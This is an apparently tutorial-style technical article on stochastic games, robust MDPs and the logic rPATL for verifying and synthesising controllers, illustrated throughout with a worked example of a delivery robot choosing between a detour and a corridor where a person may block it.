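# Stochastic games for verifying controllers against adversarial environments

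## What is a stochastic game, and what does it mean to verify a controller with one?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model in which players make choices over time and chance affects what happens next. The model consists of states, and in each state a player chooses an action that determines the probability of each possible next state. Game theorists and economists have studied such games since the 1950s. Computer scientists later began using them to check and design controllers, the programs that decide what a robot, a power network or a communication protocol does.

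When a stochastic game is used to verify a controller, it normally has two players: the controller and the environment. The environment player stands for whatever the controller must cope with but cannot command, such as a pedestrian or a network attacker. The analysis assumes that this player always picks what is worst for the controller. Real pedestrians don't behave this way, but the assumption is useful because a controller that succeeds with at least a given probability against the worst opponent will do so against every milder one. The engineer then has to list what the environment could do, which is usually easier than predicting what it will do.

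### Chains, decision processes and games

The simplest model in this family is a Markov chain, which has no players. It is a set of states, each with one probability distribution over next states. For example, if a machine breaks down on any given day with probability 0.01, the probability of a breakdown within a year has a single value, about 97%.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds one player. Each state offers several actions, each with its own probability distribution over next states. The question about the machine no longer has an answer until the player chooses a maintenance plan. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning often use MDPs with the controller as the player, which means everything else in the model has to be random.

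In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one of two players, who chooses the action there. Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022), in *Value iteration for simple stochastic games*, define the game by a finite set of states divided between the players, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. The game is an MDP if the second player has no states, and a Markov chain if every state has only one action. The field counts chance as half a player, so an MDP is called a "1½-player game" and a stochastic game a "2½-player game". Some authors put the randomness into separate random states and make the actions deterministic. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, present both versions and treat the choice as a matter of taste.

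Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game and with the proof that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which the players' rules depend only on the current state. Shapley's players choose at the same time, which makes the theory harder, and he assumed that play ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dealt with games that go on forever.

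Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) introduced the turn-based version to computer science. Antonín Kučera, in a chapter of Apt and Grädel's *Lectures in Game Theory for Computer Scientists* (2011), names Condon as the first to consider turn-based games in which one player tries to reach a target. In these games, a token moves along the edges of a graph. Player 1 moves it at "max" vertices, player 0 moves it at "min" vertices, and at "average" vertices it goes to each neighbour with equal probability. Play ends in one of two sinks, and player 1 wins in only one of them. Condon asked whether player 1 wins with probability above one half when both players play their best.

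Bertrand and colleagues show how to convert any turn-based reachability game, in polynomial time, into one that uses only fair coin flips and has the same values, so restricting these games to even chances loses no generality. For example, four coin flips can imitate odds of 0.9 to 0.1. Of the sixteen equally likely outcomes, nine lead to success, one leads to failure, and the other six restart the flips.

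### A robot, a corridor and a person

Suppose a delivery robot stands at state s0 and has to get to the far side of a building. It can take a long detour or enter a narrow corridor, s1, where a person chooses whether to yield or block. The goal, failure and crash states are final.

| State | Who chooses | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | robot | detour | goal 0.9, failure 0.1 |
| s0 | robot | corridor | s1 with probability 1 |
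| s1 | person | yield | goal 0.95, crash 0.05 |
| s1 | person | block | goal 0.6, crash 0.1, back to s0 0.3 |

A strategy is a rule that chooses a player's next action in each of that player's states, based on the play so far. It may use memory ("try the corridor twice, then give up") and may choose actions at random. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one doesn't use randomness. Once both players have fixed their strategies, no choices remain, so the game becomes a Markov chain in which the robot has a definite probability of reaching the goal.

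If the person always yields, the robot succeeds with probability 0.95 in the corridor, which is better than the detour. A designer who tested the robot only with people who yield would therefore always send it through the corridor. If the person always blocks, the robot gets through at once with probability 0.6 and returns to where it started with probability 0.3. Its chance of success x then satisfies x = 0.6 + 0.3x, so x = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. The remaining seventh of the runs end in a crash.

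The value of a state is the best worst case that the controller can secure from there. For each controller strategy σ, find the lowest success probability to which any environment strategy τ can hold it. The value is the highest of these figures:

value(s) = max over σ of min over τ of P(success from s, under σ and τ)

(In general the definition needs a supremum and an infimum, because there are infinitely many strategies. In finite turn-based games with a target to reach, a best and a worst strategy exist, so "max" and "min" are correct.)

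The detour scores 0.9 whatever the person does, and always taking the corridor scores 0.857. The following combinations of the two also score less than 0.9. Trying the corridor once and taking the detour if sent back scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87. Trying the corridor up to twice before taking the detour scores 0.861, and each further attempt allowed brings the score closer to 0.857. Tossing a fair coin at s0 every time to choose between them scores about 0.882.

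Trying plans one by one proves nothing about the plans not tried, but two equations settle the matter. The robot picks the better of its options and the person picks the worse for the robot, so

value(s0) = max(0.9, value(s1))

value(s1) = min(0.95, 0.6 + 0.3 × value(s0))

If value(s0) is 0.9, the person compares 0.95 with 0.87 and blocks, so value(s1) is 0.87. The robot then compares 0.9 with 0.87 and takes the detour, which gives 0.9 for value(s0) again. Every play of this game eventually ends with probability 1, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that the equations for such games have only one solution. The detour is therefore the robot's best worst-case choice, with a value of 0.9. For large games, a computer has to approximate the solution iteratively.

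In the definition of value, the controller commits to a strategy first and the environment player replies. In this game, the controller loses nothing by going first. If the person commits first instead, they can yield, in which case the robot's best reply scores 0.95, or block, in which case its best reply is the detour, which scores 0.9. The person blocks, so the value is still 0.9. A game is called determined if both orders give the same value. Bertrand and colleagues cite a theorem of Maitra and Sudderth showing that stochastic games are determined for essentially any bounded measure of success.

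In turn-based reachability games, where one player tries to reach a set of target states, each player provably has a strategy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. An optimal controller can therefore be a lookup table with one action per state, which is easy to store and inspect. The table can still be large, since realistic models can have millions of states.

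Besides reaching a target, a controller can have a safety objective, which is to never enter bad states. It meets this objective exactly when its opponent fails to reach those states. *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (2008) states that the controller's value for staying safe and the opponent's value for reaching the bad states therefore add up to 1, and that simple lookup-table strategies are enough for safety in turn-based games. In the robot's case, the bad states are failure and crash, and the person can bring them about with probability at most 0.1. If the crash is the only bad state, the detour keeps the robot safe with probability 1.

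An expected-reward objective assigns a number to each state, such as time spent or energy used, and the players try to raise or lower the expected total. Suppose the detour takes six minutes and each trip into the corridor takes two. To minimize expected duration alone, the robot should always enter the corridor, because the average is at most 2/0.7, or about 2.9 minutes, even if a person blocks it every time. But this strategy crashes in up to one run in seven. The value of a game and the strategy that achieves it therefore depend on the objective.

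The lookup-table result does not extend to every objective either. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) gives a one-player example that applies directly to robots. A player that must visit two places infinitely often, passing through a junction between them, cannot do so with a fixed action at the junction. It needs one bit of memory to record which place it visited last.

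### From a model to a guarantee

Checking such models by algorithm is called probabilistic model checking. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace it to the 1980s, when researchers used Markov chains and MDPs to prove randomised algorithms correct. Stochastic games were added later. Kwiatkowska et al. also describe a shift in purpose, clearest in robotics. Instead of only checking whether a finished system meets its specification, users increasingly ask the software to construct a controller that does. Randour calls the resulting strategy a formal blueprint for a real controller.

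Verification starts with a model. Someone has to decide, from test data or engineering judgement, what the states are, which player chooses in each one, and what the probabilities are. A model can have millions of states, so people don't enter them by hand. In PRISM-games, a widely used model checker for stochastic games, the user writes a short program of modules and variables, with rules for how the variables change, and the software expands it into the full game.

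The next step is to specify the property, which states precisely what the controller must achieve. Users write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. *PRISM-games* (Parker, 2024) gives an example much like the robot's requirement, in which one robot must be able to ensure, with probability at least 0.9, that it reaches its goal without first entering a hazard, whatever the other players do.

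The solver then computes the value and compares it with the threshold. For the corridor game, the requirement "at least 0.9" holds and "at least 0.95" does not. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) distinguishes verification, which determines whether a good enough controller strategy exists, from synthesis, which constructs one. A negative answer is also informative, because in a determined game it means the environment has a strategy that keeps every controller below the threshold. Here, the person can hold every robot strategy to at most 0.9 by always blocking. An engineer who wants 0.95 could consider a wider corridor or a more reliable detour.

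To verify a controller that already exists, we write its strategy into the model, so that the robot has no choices left. The model is then an MDP in which only the environment player makes choices, and the solver looks for the worst that this player can do. For a robot that always takes the corridor, the worst-case value is 0.857. A better controller could raise it to 0.9.

The computation has to produce the strategy along with the value, because choosing actions from the values alone can fail. Suppose the robot could also wait at s0. Waiting leads back to s0, which is worth 0.9, so it looks exactly as good as the detour, but a robot that always waits never reaches the target. Bertrand and colleagues give an example of this problem with three states, including the target, and conclude that an optimal strategy must also make progress towards the target.

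In practice, people seldom run these steps just once and in order. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, notes that modern uses go beyond this linear workflow and that people call the checker from inside their own tools.

Verification guarantees that if the robot takes the detour whenever it is at s0, it reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 whatever strategy the person uses, including strategies that depend on earlier encounters or on coin tosses. The robot may still fail with probability up to 0.1. The guarantee also covers only the moves in the table. A controller that uses the corridor has no guarantee against a person who leaves a trolley there and walks off, because the model doesn't include that action.

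The detour avoids the person altogether, so its guarantee depends only on the estimated success rate of 0.9. The robot should prefer the detour as long as its true success rate is above 6/7 (about 0.857), the rate the corridor guarantees against constant blocking. If the detour's true rate were 0.85, the guarantee of 0.9 would be false and the detour would be slightly worse than the corridor.

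## Which uncertainty about the environment should be treated as an opponent, and which as chance?

An MDP has only one player, so whoever builds one has to decide whose choices that player makes. Parker describes the player as either a malicious environment, against which the analysis checks a property, or a controller, for which the analysis looks for a strategy. The corridor game has choices of both kinds, so a single player gives the wrong answer either way. Maximizing the robot's chance of success makes the person yield and gives 0.95, which no robot can guarantee. Minimizing it gives 0.857, which ignores the robot's freedom to take the detour. The game assigns the robot's and the person's choices to separate players and gives 0.9.

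An MDP can give a sensible answer even when the environment includes a person, if the modeller assigns probabilities to the person's choices. So for each uncertain part of the environment, the modeller chooses whether to assign probabilities or model it as a player.

### Grounds for each

Kwiatkowska lists component failures, unreliable communication and sensor imprecision among the uncertainties that probabilities describe well. Engineers can measure how often these happen, and the frequency doesn't depend on what the controller is trying to do. For example, a motor doesn't fail more often because a parcel is urgent. A probability measured in tests is only accurate if the frequency stays the same in real use.

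Treating repeated events as chance also requires them to be independent once the current state is known, which modellers easily overlook. Suppose people block one corridor entry in ten. In one building, everybody blocks now and then, at random. In another, one person in ten always blocks, the others never do, and whoever is in the corridor stays there. A robot that has just been sent back should try again in the first building, where the corridor has a value of 0.943 (calculated below). In the second building it has just met someone who always blocks, so trying again has a value of 0.857 and the detour is better. The optimal policy of an MDP with a blocking probability of 0.1 is to try again in both buildings.

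*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats both situations in general form. If chance picks the transition probabilities once, at the start, as in the building with the stubborn minority, the problem is a "multi-model MDP", which is intractable in general even with two candidate models. If chance picks them afresh at every step, only their average matters. A blocking rate that varies randomly around an average of 0.1 from one entry to the next therefore has the same effect as a fixed rate of 0.1.

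An opponent is the better model when there are no data, when the other party has goals of its own, or when conditions may shift after deployment. An attacker on a network chooses the attack after studying the defence, so the frequency of past attacks is little help in predicting the next one. Pedestrians who learn that a robot always backs off may also block it more often than they did in the first week of tests. The frequency of blocking then depends on the robot's strategy, so the designer can't write it into a model before choosing that strategy.

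Treating all uncertainty as an opponent doesn't work either. If the opponent also decides whether the detour succeeds and how each trip into the corridor ends, it can make every run fail, so every strategy has value 0. To distinguish good controllers from poor ones, the model must assign probabilities to faults, or at least limit how often the opponent may cause them.

### What a wrong decision costs

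Let q be the probability that the person blocks, independently on each entry. A robot that always uses the corridor succeeds with probability x, where

x = (1 − q) × 0.95 + q × (0.6 + 0.3x), so x = (0.95 − 0.35q) / (1 − 0.3q)

For q = 0.1 this is 0.915/0.97, or about 0.943.

| Blocking probability q | Success by corridor | Success by detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.9 | corridor |
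| 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.9 | corridor |
| 0.3 | 0.929 | 0.9 | corridor |
| 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.9 | equal |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.9 | detour |

If people block the corridor one time in ten, a robot that takes the detour to guard against constant blocking loses 0.043 in delivery probability, or 43 deliveries in a thousand. A robot that trusts the measured rate of 0.1 and takes the corridor loses the same amount if people always block. If these were the only two possibilities, an engineer who cared only about deliveries should choose the corridor unless constant blocking seemed at least as likely as not.

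On the corridor route, the robot crashes in 5.7% of runs if q is 0.1 and in 14.3% if the person always blocks. It never crashes on the detour. If a crash can injure someone, the two mistakes are no longer equally serious, and the case for assuming an opponent is much stronger.

A choice can also remain correct after its guarantee fails. The guarantee of 0.943 is false for any blocking rate above 0.1, but using the corridor remains the correct decision until the rate passes the break-even point of 0.625.

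### Ranges in place of numbers

An engineer often can't justify a single value for a probability but can justify a range. A robust MDP therefore gives each state and action an uncertainty set, a set of possible distributions over next states, and the analysis assumes the worst one. In an interval MDP, a lower and an upper bound on each probability define the set. Other common sets contain every distribution within some distance of an estimate.

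Suppose the blocking probability lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3. The worst case for the corridor is 0.3, so the robot takes the corridor with a guarantee of 0.929 as long as the rate stays in the range. Shrinking the range to the single point 0.1 gives the MDP, with a guarantee of 0.943, and widening it to everything from 0 to 1 gives the original game, with a value of 0.9. Chance and opponent are therefore two ends of a scale, and the width of the range determines where a model falls between them. To justify the corridor, the engineer only has to establish that people block less than 62.5% of the time, which takes far less evidence than establishing that they block 10% of the time.

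If a set built from data contains the true probabilities with probability 95%, the robust strategy does at least as well as its computed worst case with probability at least 95%. Grand-Clément leaves the proof as an exercise.

### Turning a robust MDP into a game

A robust MDP can be turned into a stochastic game by adding an opponent who chooses the worst case. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the construction. For every state s and action a, it adds a state that belongs to the environment. When the controller picks a in s, play moves to this new state with certainty. There the environment picks a distribution from the uncertainty set, and chance draws the next state from it. The added states contribute nothing to the reward. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the game has the same value as the robust MDP, for both total reward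 and long-run average reward.

A range contains infinitely many distributions, so the environment seems to need infinitely many actions. For many sets, including all interval sets, it needs only the corners. The controller's expected prospects are a weighted average over next states, so they change linearly with the probabilities, and a linear function on a flat-sided set is always lowest at a corner. The corridor has two:

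| State | Who chooses | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | robot | detour | goal 0.9, failure 0.1 |
| s0 | robot | corridor | new state e with probability 1 |
| e | environment | rate 0.05 | goal 0.9325, crash 0.0525, back to s0 0.015 |
| e | environment | rate 0.3 | goal 0.845, crash 0.065, back to s0 0.09 |

The environment picks the rate of 0.3, and solving v = 0.845 + 0.09v gives the same 0.929 as before.

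This environment player may choose a different rate on every visit and may remember the whole history, whereas in a real building the rate may be one fixed but unknown number. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that this extra freedom gives the environment no advantage when the uncertainty sets have finitely many corners and the objective is total reward, because both sides then have memoryless optimal strategies.

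The translation also works in reverse. Yielding and blocking can become the two corners of an uncertainty set, which turns the original corridor game into a robust MDP. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalence in both directions for sets with finitely many corners. The translation preserves the whole probability distribution of the reward, up to a constant factor, so it also holds for measures of risk, such as the average over the worst 5% of runs. A robust MDP is therefore as hard to solve as a turn-based game, for which nobody knows an algorithm guaranteed to be fast. Replacing an opponent with a range makes the answer less pessimistic but doesn't make the problem easier in general.

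### Rectangularity: how much the opponent may coordinate

The construction assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if the opponent's choice of distribution for one state-action pair never restricts its choice for another. It is s-rectangular if choices in one state never restrict choices in another, but choices for different actions in the same state may restrict each other.

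An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows the difference. A robot passes a pair of doors many times, and exactly one of the two is unlocked. If it is always the same door, the robot finds out at the first attempt and succeeds from then on. If the opponent can switch the doors before each attempt, past attempts don't help, and the best the robot can do is toss a coin and succeed half the time. An (s,a)-rectangular model lets the opponent set each door independently, so it can lock whichever one the robot tries, and the robot never succeeds. The facts about the doors are the same in all three models, which differ only in when the opponent chooses and what it knows by then.

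Grand-Clément translates an (s,a)-rectangular set into a turn-based game, since the opponent moves after seeing the action. An s-rectangular set becomes a concurrent game if it is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The controller may then need to choose at random, as with the doors. For endless runs, *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) reports that an optimal strategy for an s-rectangular model may not exist, or may have to depend on the history.

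Neither definition covers links between different states. For example, the robot might cross two wings of a building while a cleaning crew works in one of them. A wet floor cuts the chance of a safe crossing from 1 to 0.8. If the crew stays in one wing all day, the robot gets through both with probability 0.8. A rectangular model lets the opponent choose separately for each wing, so it can wet both floors and lower the probability to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

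The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, because the rectangular set contains every situation that can occur, as well as some that can't. It is exact if the crew can move while the robot is on its way. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, any uncertainty set has the same worst case as its rectangular extension if the opponent sees the current state and can choose new probabilities at every step. Assuming rectangularity therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee when the uncertain factor could really change between one step and the next in response to where the controller is.

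The rectangular model is too pessimistic only when the conditions that hurt the robot in one place help it in another. If rain instead wets both floors or neither, the opponent would choose rain in both wings anyway, so 0.64 is correct even when the factor is fixed.

Dropping the assumption altogether makes it NP-hard even to compute the worst case for a fixed strategy. Grand-Clément shows this by encoding in that computation the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The best strategy may also need to remember the past, because a controller facing fixed but unknown probabilities can learn from what happens. A common fix is to record the link in the state. If the opponent first chooses the crew's wing and the state records that choice, the answer is 0.8 again, but the model is larger.

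### Solving these models in practice

The construction can produce very large games, because a set given by intervals may have exponentially many corners. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid building the game by finding the opponent's best reply directly each time their algorithm updates the estimate for a state. For intervals, the algorithm gives each possible next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their maximum. Their prototype solves robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute.

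Error bounds have been proved for the case where every distribution in an uncertainty set agrees on which next states are possible. Otherwise, a tiny change in a probability can cause a large change in the result. Suppose, for example, that a process succeeds at each step with probability p, fails with probability p², and otherwise repeats. The chance of eventual success is 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the process repeats forever and the chance is 0. An opponent who chooses p to make success as likely as possible can get the chance as close to 1 as it likes but never reach it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a range of probabilities includes zero or only comes near it.

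In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) study policy iteration for robust MDPs with s-rectangular sets and for Markov games, another name for concurrent stochastic games. Much as above, they use games for strategic adversaries and robust MDPs for decisions based on imperfect data. Policy iteration fixes a strategy for each side, computes the exact value of that pair, and then improves the strategies. Each round makes progress when there is one player, but with two, an improvement for one side can undo an improvement for the other, and the method can cycle.

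Filar and Tolwinski published a remedy in 1991 with a proof that it works, but Badger and colleagues found a three-state game on which it never finishes. Their own algorithm accepts the fast step only if it brings the estimates sufficiently closer to satisfying the game's equations, or if a limited number of ordinary value-iteration steps afterwards can make up the shortfall. Otherwise it discards the fast step and takes one value-iteration step from the old estimates. This algorithm provably converges, and in the worst case it needs no more computation than value iteration.

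On their larger inventory problems, which have 40 to 200 states, it took a median of 84.8 seconds, against 23,629.6 seconds (more than six and a half hours) for value iteration. On a gambling problem it was only about twice as fast, at 54.3 seconds against 106.6. These models are far smaller than those Meggendorfer and colleagues solve. This is partly because the opponent's choices for different actions depend on each other in an s-rectangular set, so each update requires solving an optimization problem over all the actions together.

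### Limiting the opponent

A modeller who needs an opponent can still restrict the opponent's moves. Each restriction raises the game's value or leaves it unchanged, but the guarantee then holds only if the real environment obeys the restriction.

A budget limits the opponent to k departures from normal behaviour. Grand-Clément describes this under the name "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" and solves it as a turn-based game whose state includes a count of the departures. The game contains k + 1 copies of the original model. Each departure moves play to the next copy, and the last copy allows only normal behaviour.

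Suppose people in the corridor normally yield and can block at most once. The robot's worst-case probability of success there is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.885, compared with 0.9 by the detour, so the detour is better for a single delivery. Over many deliveries, a limit on blocks can make the corridor the better choice. Each block lowers the expected number of successes by 0.95 − 0.885 = 0.065. With at most five blocks in a hundred separate deliveries, a robot that always uses the corridor completes at least 94.7 on average, compared with 90 by the detour. The corridor remains better for any limit up to 76 blocks.

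The controller has to see how much of the budget the opponent has used. A robot can count deliberate blocks if people otherwise always yield. If people normally block one time in ten, it can't tell an ordinary block from a deliberate one, so it can't follow a strategy that depends on the count. Grand-Clément raises the same difficulty about the model in general.

A fairness assumption rules out behaviour such as blocking for ever. In the original corridor it changes nothing, because every blocked attempt has a 70% chance of ending the run, so a person who blocks a hundred times and then yields does practically as much damage as one who never yields. Fairness does matter if blocking always sends the robot back unharmed. Without the assumption, a robot that keeps trying the corridor may never arrive, so the value of that strategy is 0. With it, the robot eventually gets through and succeeds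 with probability 0.95, which is better than taking the detour.

The guarantee then has no deadline, since a fair person may still block the robot a million times before yielding. A lower bound on the probability of yielding is a stronger assumption, and it limits the average number of attempts. If the person yields with probability at least 0.001 on each attempt, the robot also succeeds with probability 0.95, and it needs at most 1,000 attempts on average.

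The modeller can also state an assumption A about the environment's behaviour and ask for a controller that achieves the goal B whenever A holds. Parker describes contracts of this form, written A → B, as a way for a system's components to rely on each other. If the assumption is that people always yield, the corridor guarantees a 0.95 probability of achieving the goal.

The contract guarantees nothing when people break the assumption, so it is worth solving the game again without it. The corridor gives 0.95 with the assumption and 0.857 without it, while the detour gives 0.9 in both cases, and the engineer can weigh the two routes on that basis. A contract of the form "if A then B" is also satisfied whenever A is false. If the controller's own actions can cause the environment to break the assumption, the solver may therefore return a controller that does so and never reaches the goal. The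 safe course is to assume only things that the controller cannot influence.

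## How does the logic rPATL state what a controller can guarantee?

A requirement such as "the robot can reach the goal with probability at least 0.9, whatever the person does" involves certain players, a bound on a probability, and an event. In the logic rPATL, each of these has its own place:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal]

The rPATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal] is true in a state if the players in the set C, called the coalition, have a strategy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9, whatever strategies the other players use. F goal means that the run eventually reaches the goal.

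rPATL stands for "probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards". Chen, Forejt and colleagues introduced it in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2012) by adding rewards to an earlier logic, PATL, which combines ATL and PCTL. The brackets come from ATL, a logic for games without chance, in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F goal means that the coalition C can force the run to the goal. The P operator comes from PCTL, a logic for Markov chains and MDPs. With rewards, a formula can also bound expected time or energy use.

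### The grammar

State formulas are true or false in a state, and path formulas are true or false of a whole run.

| Formula | Kind | True when |
|---|---|---|
| a label, such as goal | state | the state carries the label |
| ¬φ, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | state | φ is false; both are true |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] | state | C can ensure that ψ has probability at least q |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R≤x [F φ] | state | C can ensure that the expected reward collected before reaching φ is at most x |
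| X φ | path | φ is true in the next state |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | path | φ₂ becomes true at some point, and φ₁ is true until then |
| φ₁ U≤k φ₂ | path | the same, within k steps |

P and R accept any of the bounds <, ≤, ≥ and >. F φ is short for "true U φ". Safety objectives also need G φ, "φ is always true". Chen and colleagues derive G from F, because ensuring that an event has probability at least q is the same as ensuring that its opposite has probability at most 1 − q. "The robot never crashes" therefore becomes ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≤0 [F crash].

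### Four requirements on the robot

In the corridor game, the label "end" marks the three final states, and the reward "minutes" is six for the detour and two for each trip into the corridor.

| Requirement | Formula | Answer at s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal] | true (detour) |
| Never crash | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [G ¬crash] | true (detour) |
| Finish the run within three minutes on average | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ R≤3 [F end] | true (corridor) |
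| Best guaranteed chance of reaching the goal within five minutes | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F minutes≤5 goal] | 0.78 (corridor) |

The last formula is a numerical query, which returns the value instead of comparing it with a threshold. It also uses an extension from the 2013 version of the logic that limits the reward on each run. An average of 2.9 minutes can still include very long runs, whereas a deadline counts every late arrival as a failure. With a five-minute deadline, the six-minute detour is too slow, but there is time for two trips into the corridor. A blocked last trip succeeds with probability 0.6, so the probability of success over both trips is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. With a six-minute deadline, the detour arrives in time and the probability rises to 0.9.

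To compute this, the solver adds the remaining minutes to the state, which makes the model larger but turns the deadline into ordinary reachability.

### Moving the person into the coalition

The coalition determines who helps and who hinders. For the query Pmax=? [F goal], the four possible coalitions give these answers:

| Coalition | Value at s0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| robot and person | 0.95 | the robot enters the corridor and the person yields |
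| robot | 0.9 | the robot takes the detour because the person would block |
| person | 0.9 | the robot, now hindering, takes the detour because the person would yield |
| nobody | 0.857 | the robot keeps entering the corridor and the person keeps blocking |

Adding a player to a coalition never lowers the value, since the larger coalition can still do everything the smaller one could. From the gap between the first two rows, a designer can see that a warning light that persuaded people to yield could raise the guaranteed delivery probability by at most 0.05. In *PRISM-games* (2013), Chen, Forejt and colleagues give a similar query that computes the profit an investor in a modelled futures market could make with the market's help.

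The last row is a PCTL property of the kind used for MDPs, and its bound holds whatever the players do. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) uses this correspondence to embed the richer logic PCTL* in PATL*.

A coalition acts as one player whose members share a plan and see the whole state, so the 0.95 is based on the assumption that the robot and the person coordinate perfectly. Hidden information makes the problem much harder. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that PATL model checking is then undecidable for strategies with unlimited memory, and therefore bounds the memory.

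The 2013 version can also search for a coalition. Each player has a weight, and a formula that starts with ⟨⟨?⟩⟩ is true if some coalition whose total weight is within a given limit can achieve the bound. If each component is a player with weight 1, an engineer can use this to find how many components have to cooperate.

### Rewards on runs that never arrive

rPATL has three variants of expected reward "until the goal", which differ in how they treat runs that never reach the goal. F∞ gives those runs an infinite reward, Fc gives them the reward they collected, and F0 gives them zero.

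For time, F∞ is the natural choice. Suppose again that the robot may wait at s0 without adding any minutes. Under Fc, the robot minimises its expected time by waiting for ever, which counts as 0 minutes. Under F∞, waiting for ever counts as infinite time, and the best guaranteed average is 2.9 minutes, as before. But if the target is the goal itself, the expected time under F∞ is infinite, because the detour fails one time in ten and each failure counts as infinite. The third requirement above therefore uses "end" as its target. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) keeps only F∞, the default in the model checker PRISM, and adds rewards collected over a fixed number of steps.

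Fc suits resources that a system uses whether or not it finishes, such as battery charge. F0 suits a reward that the controller receives only on completion and tries to maximize. Optimal strategies for F0 may need to remember the reward collected so far, up to a bound that can be exponentially large. For the other two variants, a lookup table from states to actions is enough. In an F0 example from Chen and colleagues, recast here with a robot collecting parcels, the robot gains one parcel per round and then either delivers everything or goes out for another round. Each further round carries a 10% risk of losing the whole load. The best strategy without memory delivers with probability 1/9 after each round and averages about 2.8 parcels. A robot that counts its rounds and delivers after the ninth averages 9 × 0.9⁸, or about 3.9.

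### How a model checker evaluates a formula

The algorithm starts with the innermost subformulas and finds, for each one, the set of states in which it is true. Labels are read off the model, and "not" and "and" are operations on sets. A coalition formula takes more work:

1. Merge the coalition into player 1 and everyone else into player 2, which gives a two-player game on the same states.
2. Compute the value of every state. For the bounds ≥ and >, player 1 maximizes and player 2 minimizes. For ≤ and <, they swap roles.
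3. Keep the states whose value meets the bound, and treat the formula as a new label on those states.

Take the requirement that the robot reach the goal with probability at least 0.9 while passing only through states from which it can still guarantee 0.88:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [(⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.88 [F goal]) U goal]

For the inner formula, the goal starts with the value 1 and all other states with 0. After one round of updates, s0 has 0.9 (detour) and s1 has 0.6 (block). The second round raises s1 to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, and later rounds change nothing. So the inner formula is true in s0 and at the goal, but false in s1. For the outer formula, the solver sets s1 to 0 because the run must not pass through it. The detour still gives 0.9, so the whole formula is true in s0.

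A formula with step bound k takes exactly k rounds to compute, and the result is exact. Without a step bound, the estimates usually approach the value but never reach it, so the solver needs a rule for when to stop.

Expected rewards raise a further difficulty because their equations can have more than one solution. With the zero-reward waiting action, the expected time v from s0 satisfies v = min(6, 2 + 0.3v, v), and every number from 0 to 2/0.7 solves this equation. The smallest solution is correct for Fc and the largest for F∞. To find the largest, Chen and colleagues first give every zero-reward state a small positive reward, which produces an overestimate. They then restore the true rewards and iterate down from that estimate.

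### Bounds, negation and strategies that don't carry over

The robot's value is exactly 0.9, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal] is true and the same formula with >0.9 is false. The distinction matters in practice when the threshold equals the value. For a robot that always uses the corridor, the estimates of the value climb through 0.6, 0.78 and 0.834 towards 6/7. A solver that checked ≥6/7 against these estimates would return "false" at every round, although the formula is true.

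Negation is easy to misplace. ¬⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F goal] means that the robot can't guarantee reaching the goal with probability at least 0.95. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P<0.95 [F goal] means that the robot can force that probability below 0.95, which few designers want to know. ⟨⟨robot, person⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F goal] and ⟨⟨robot, person⟩⟩ P<0.9 [F goal] are both true, because the robot and the person together can ensure either result by choosing different strategies.

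The correct opposite changes the coalition as well as the bound. If the robot can't guarantee 0.95, then the person can keep the probability below 0.95:

¬⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F goal] is equivalent to ⟨⟨person⟩⟩ P<0.95 [F goal]

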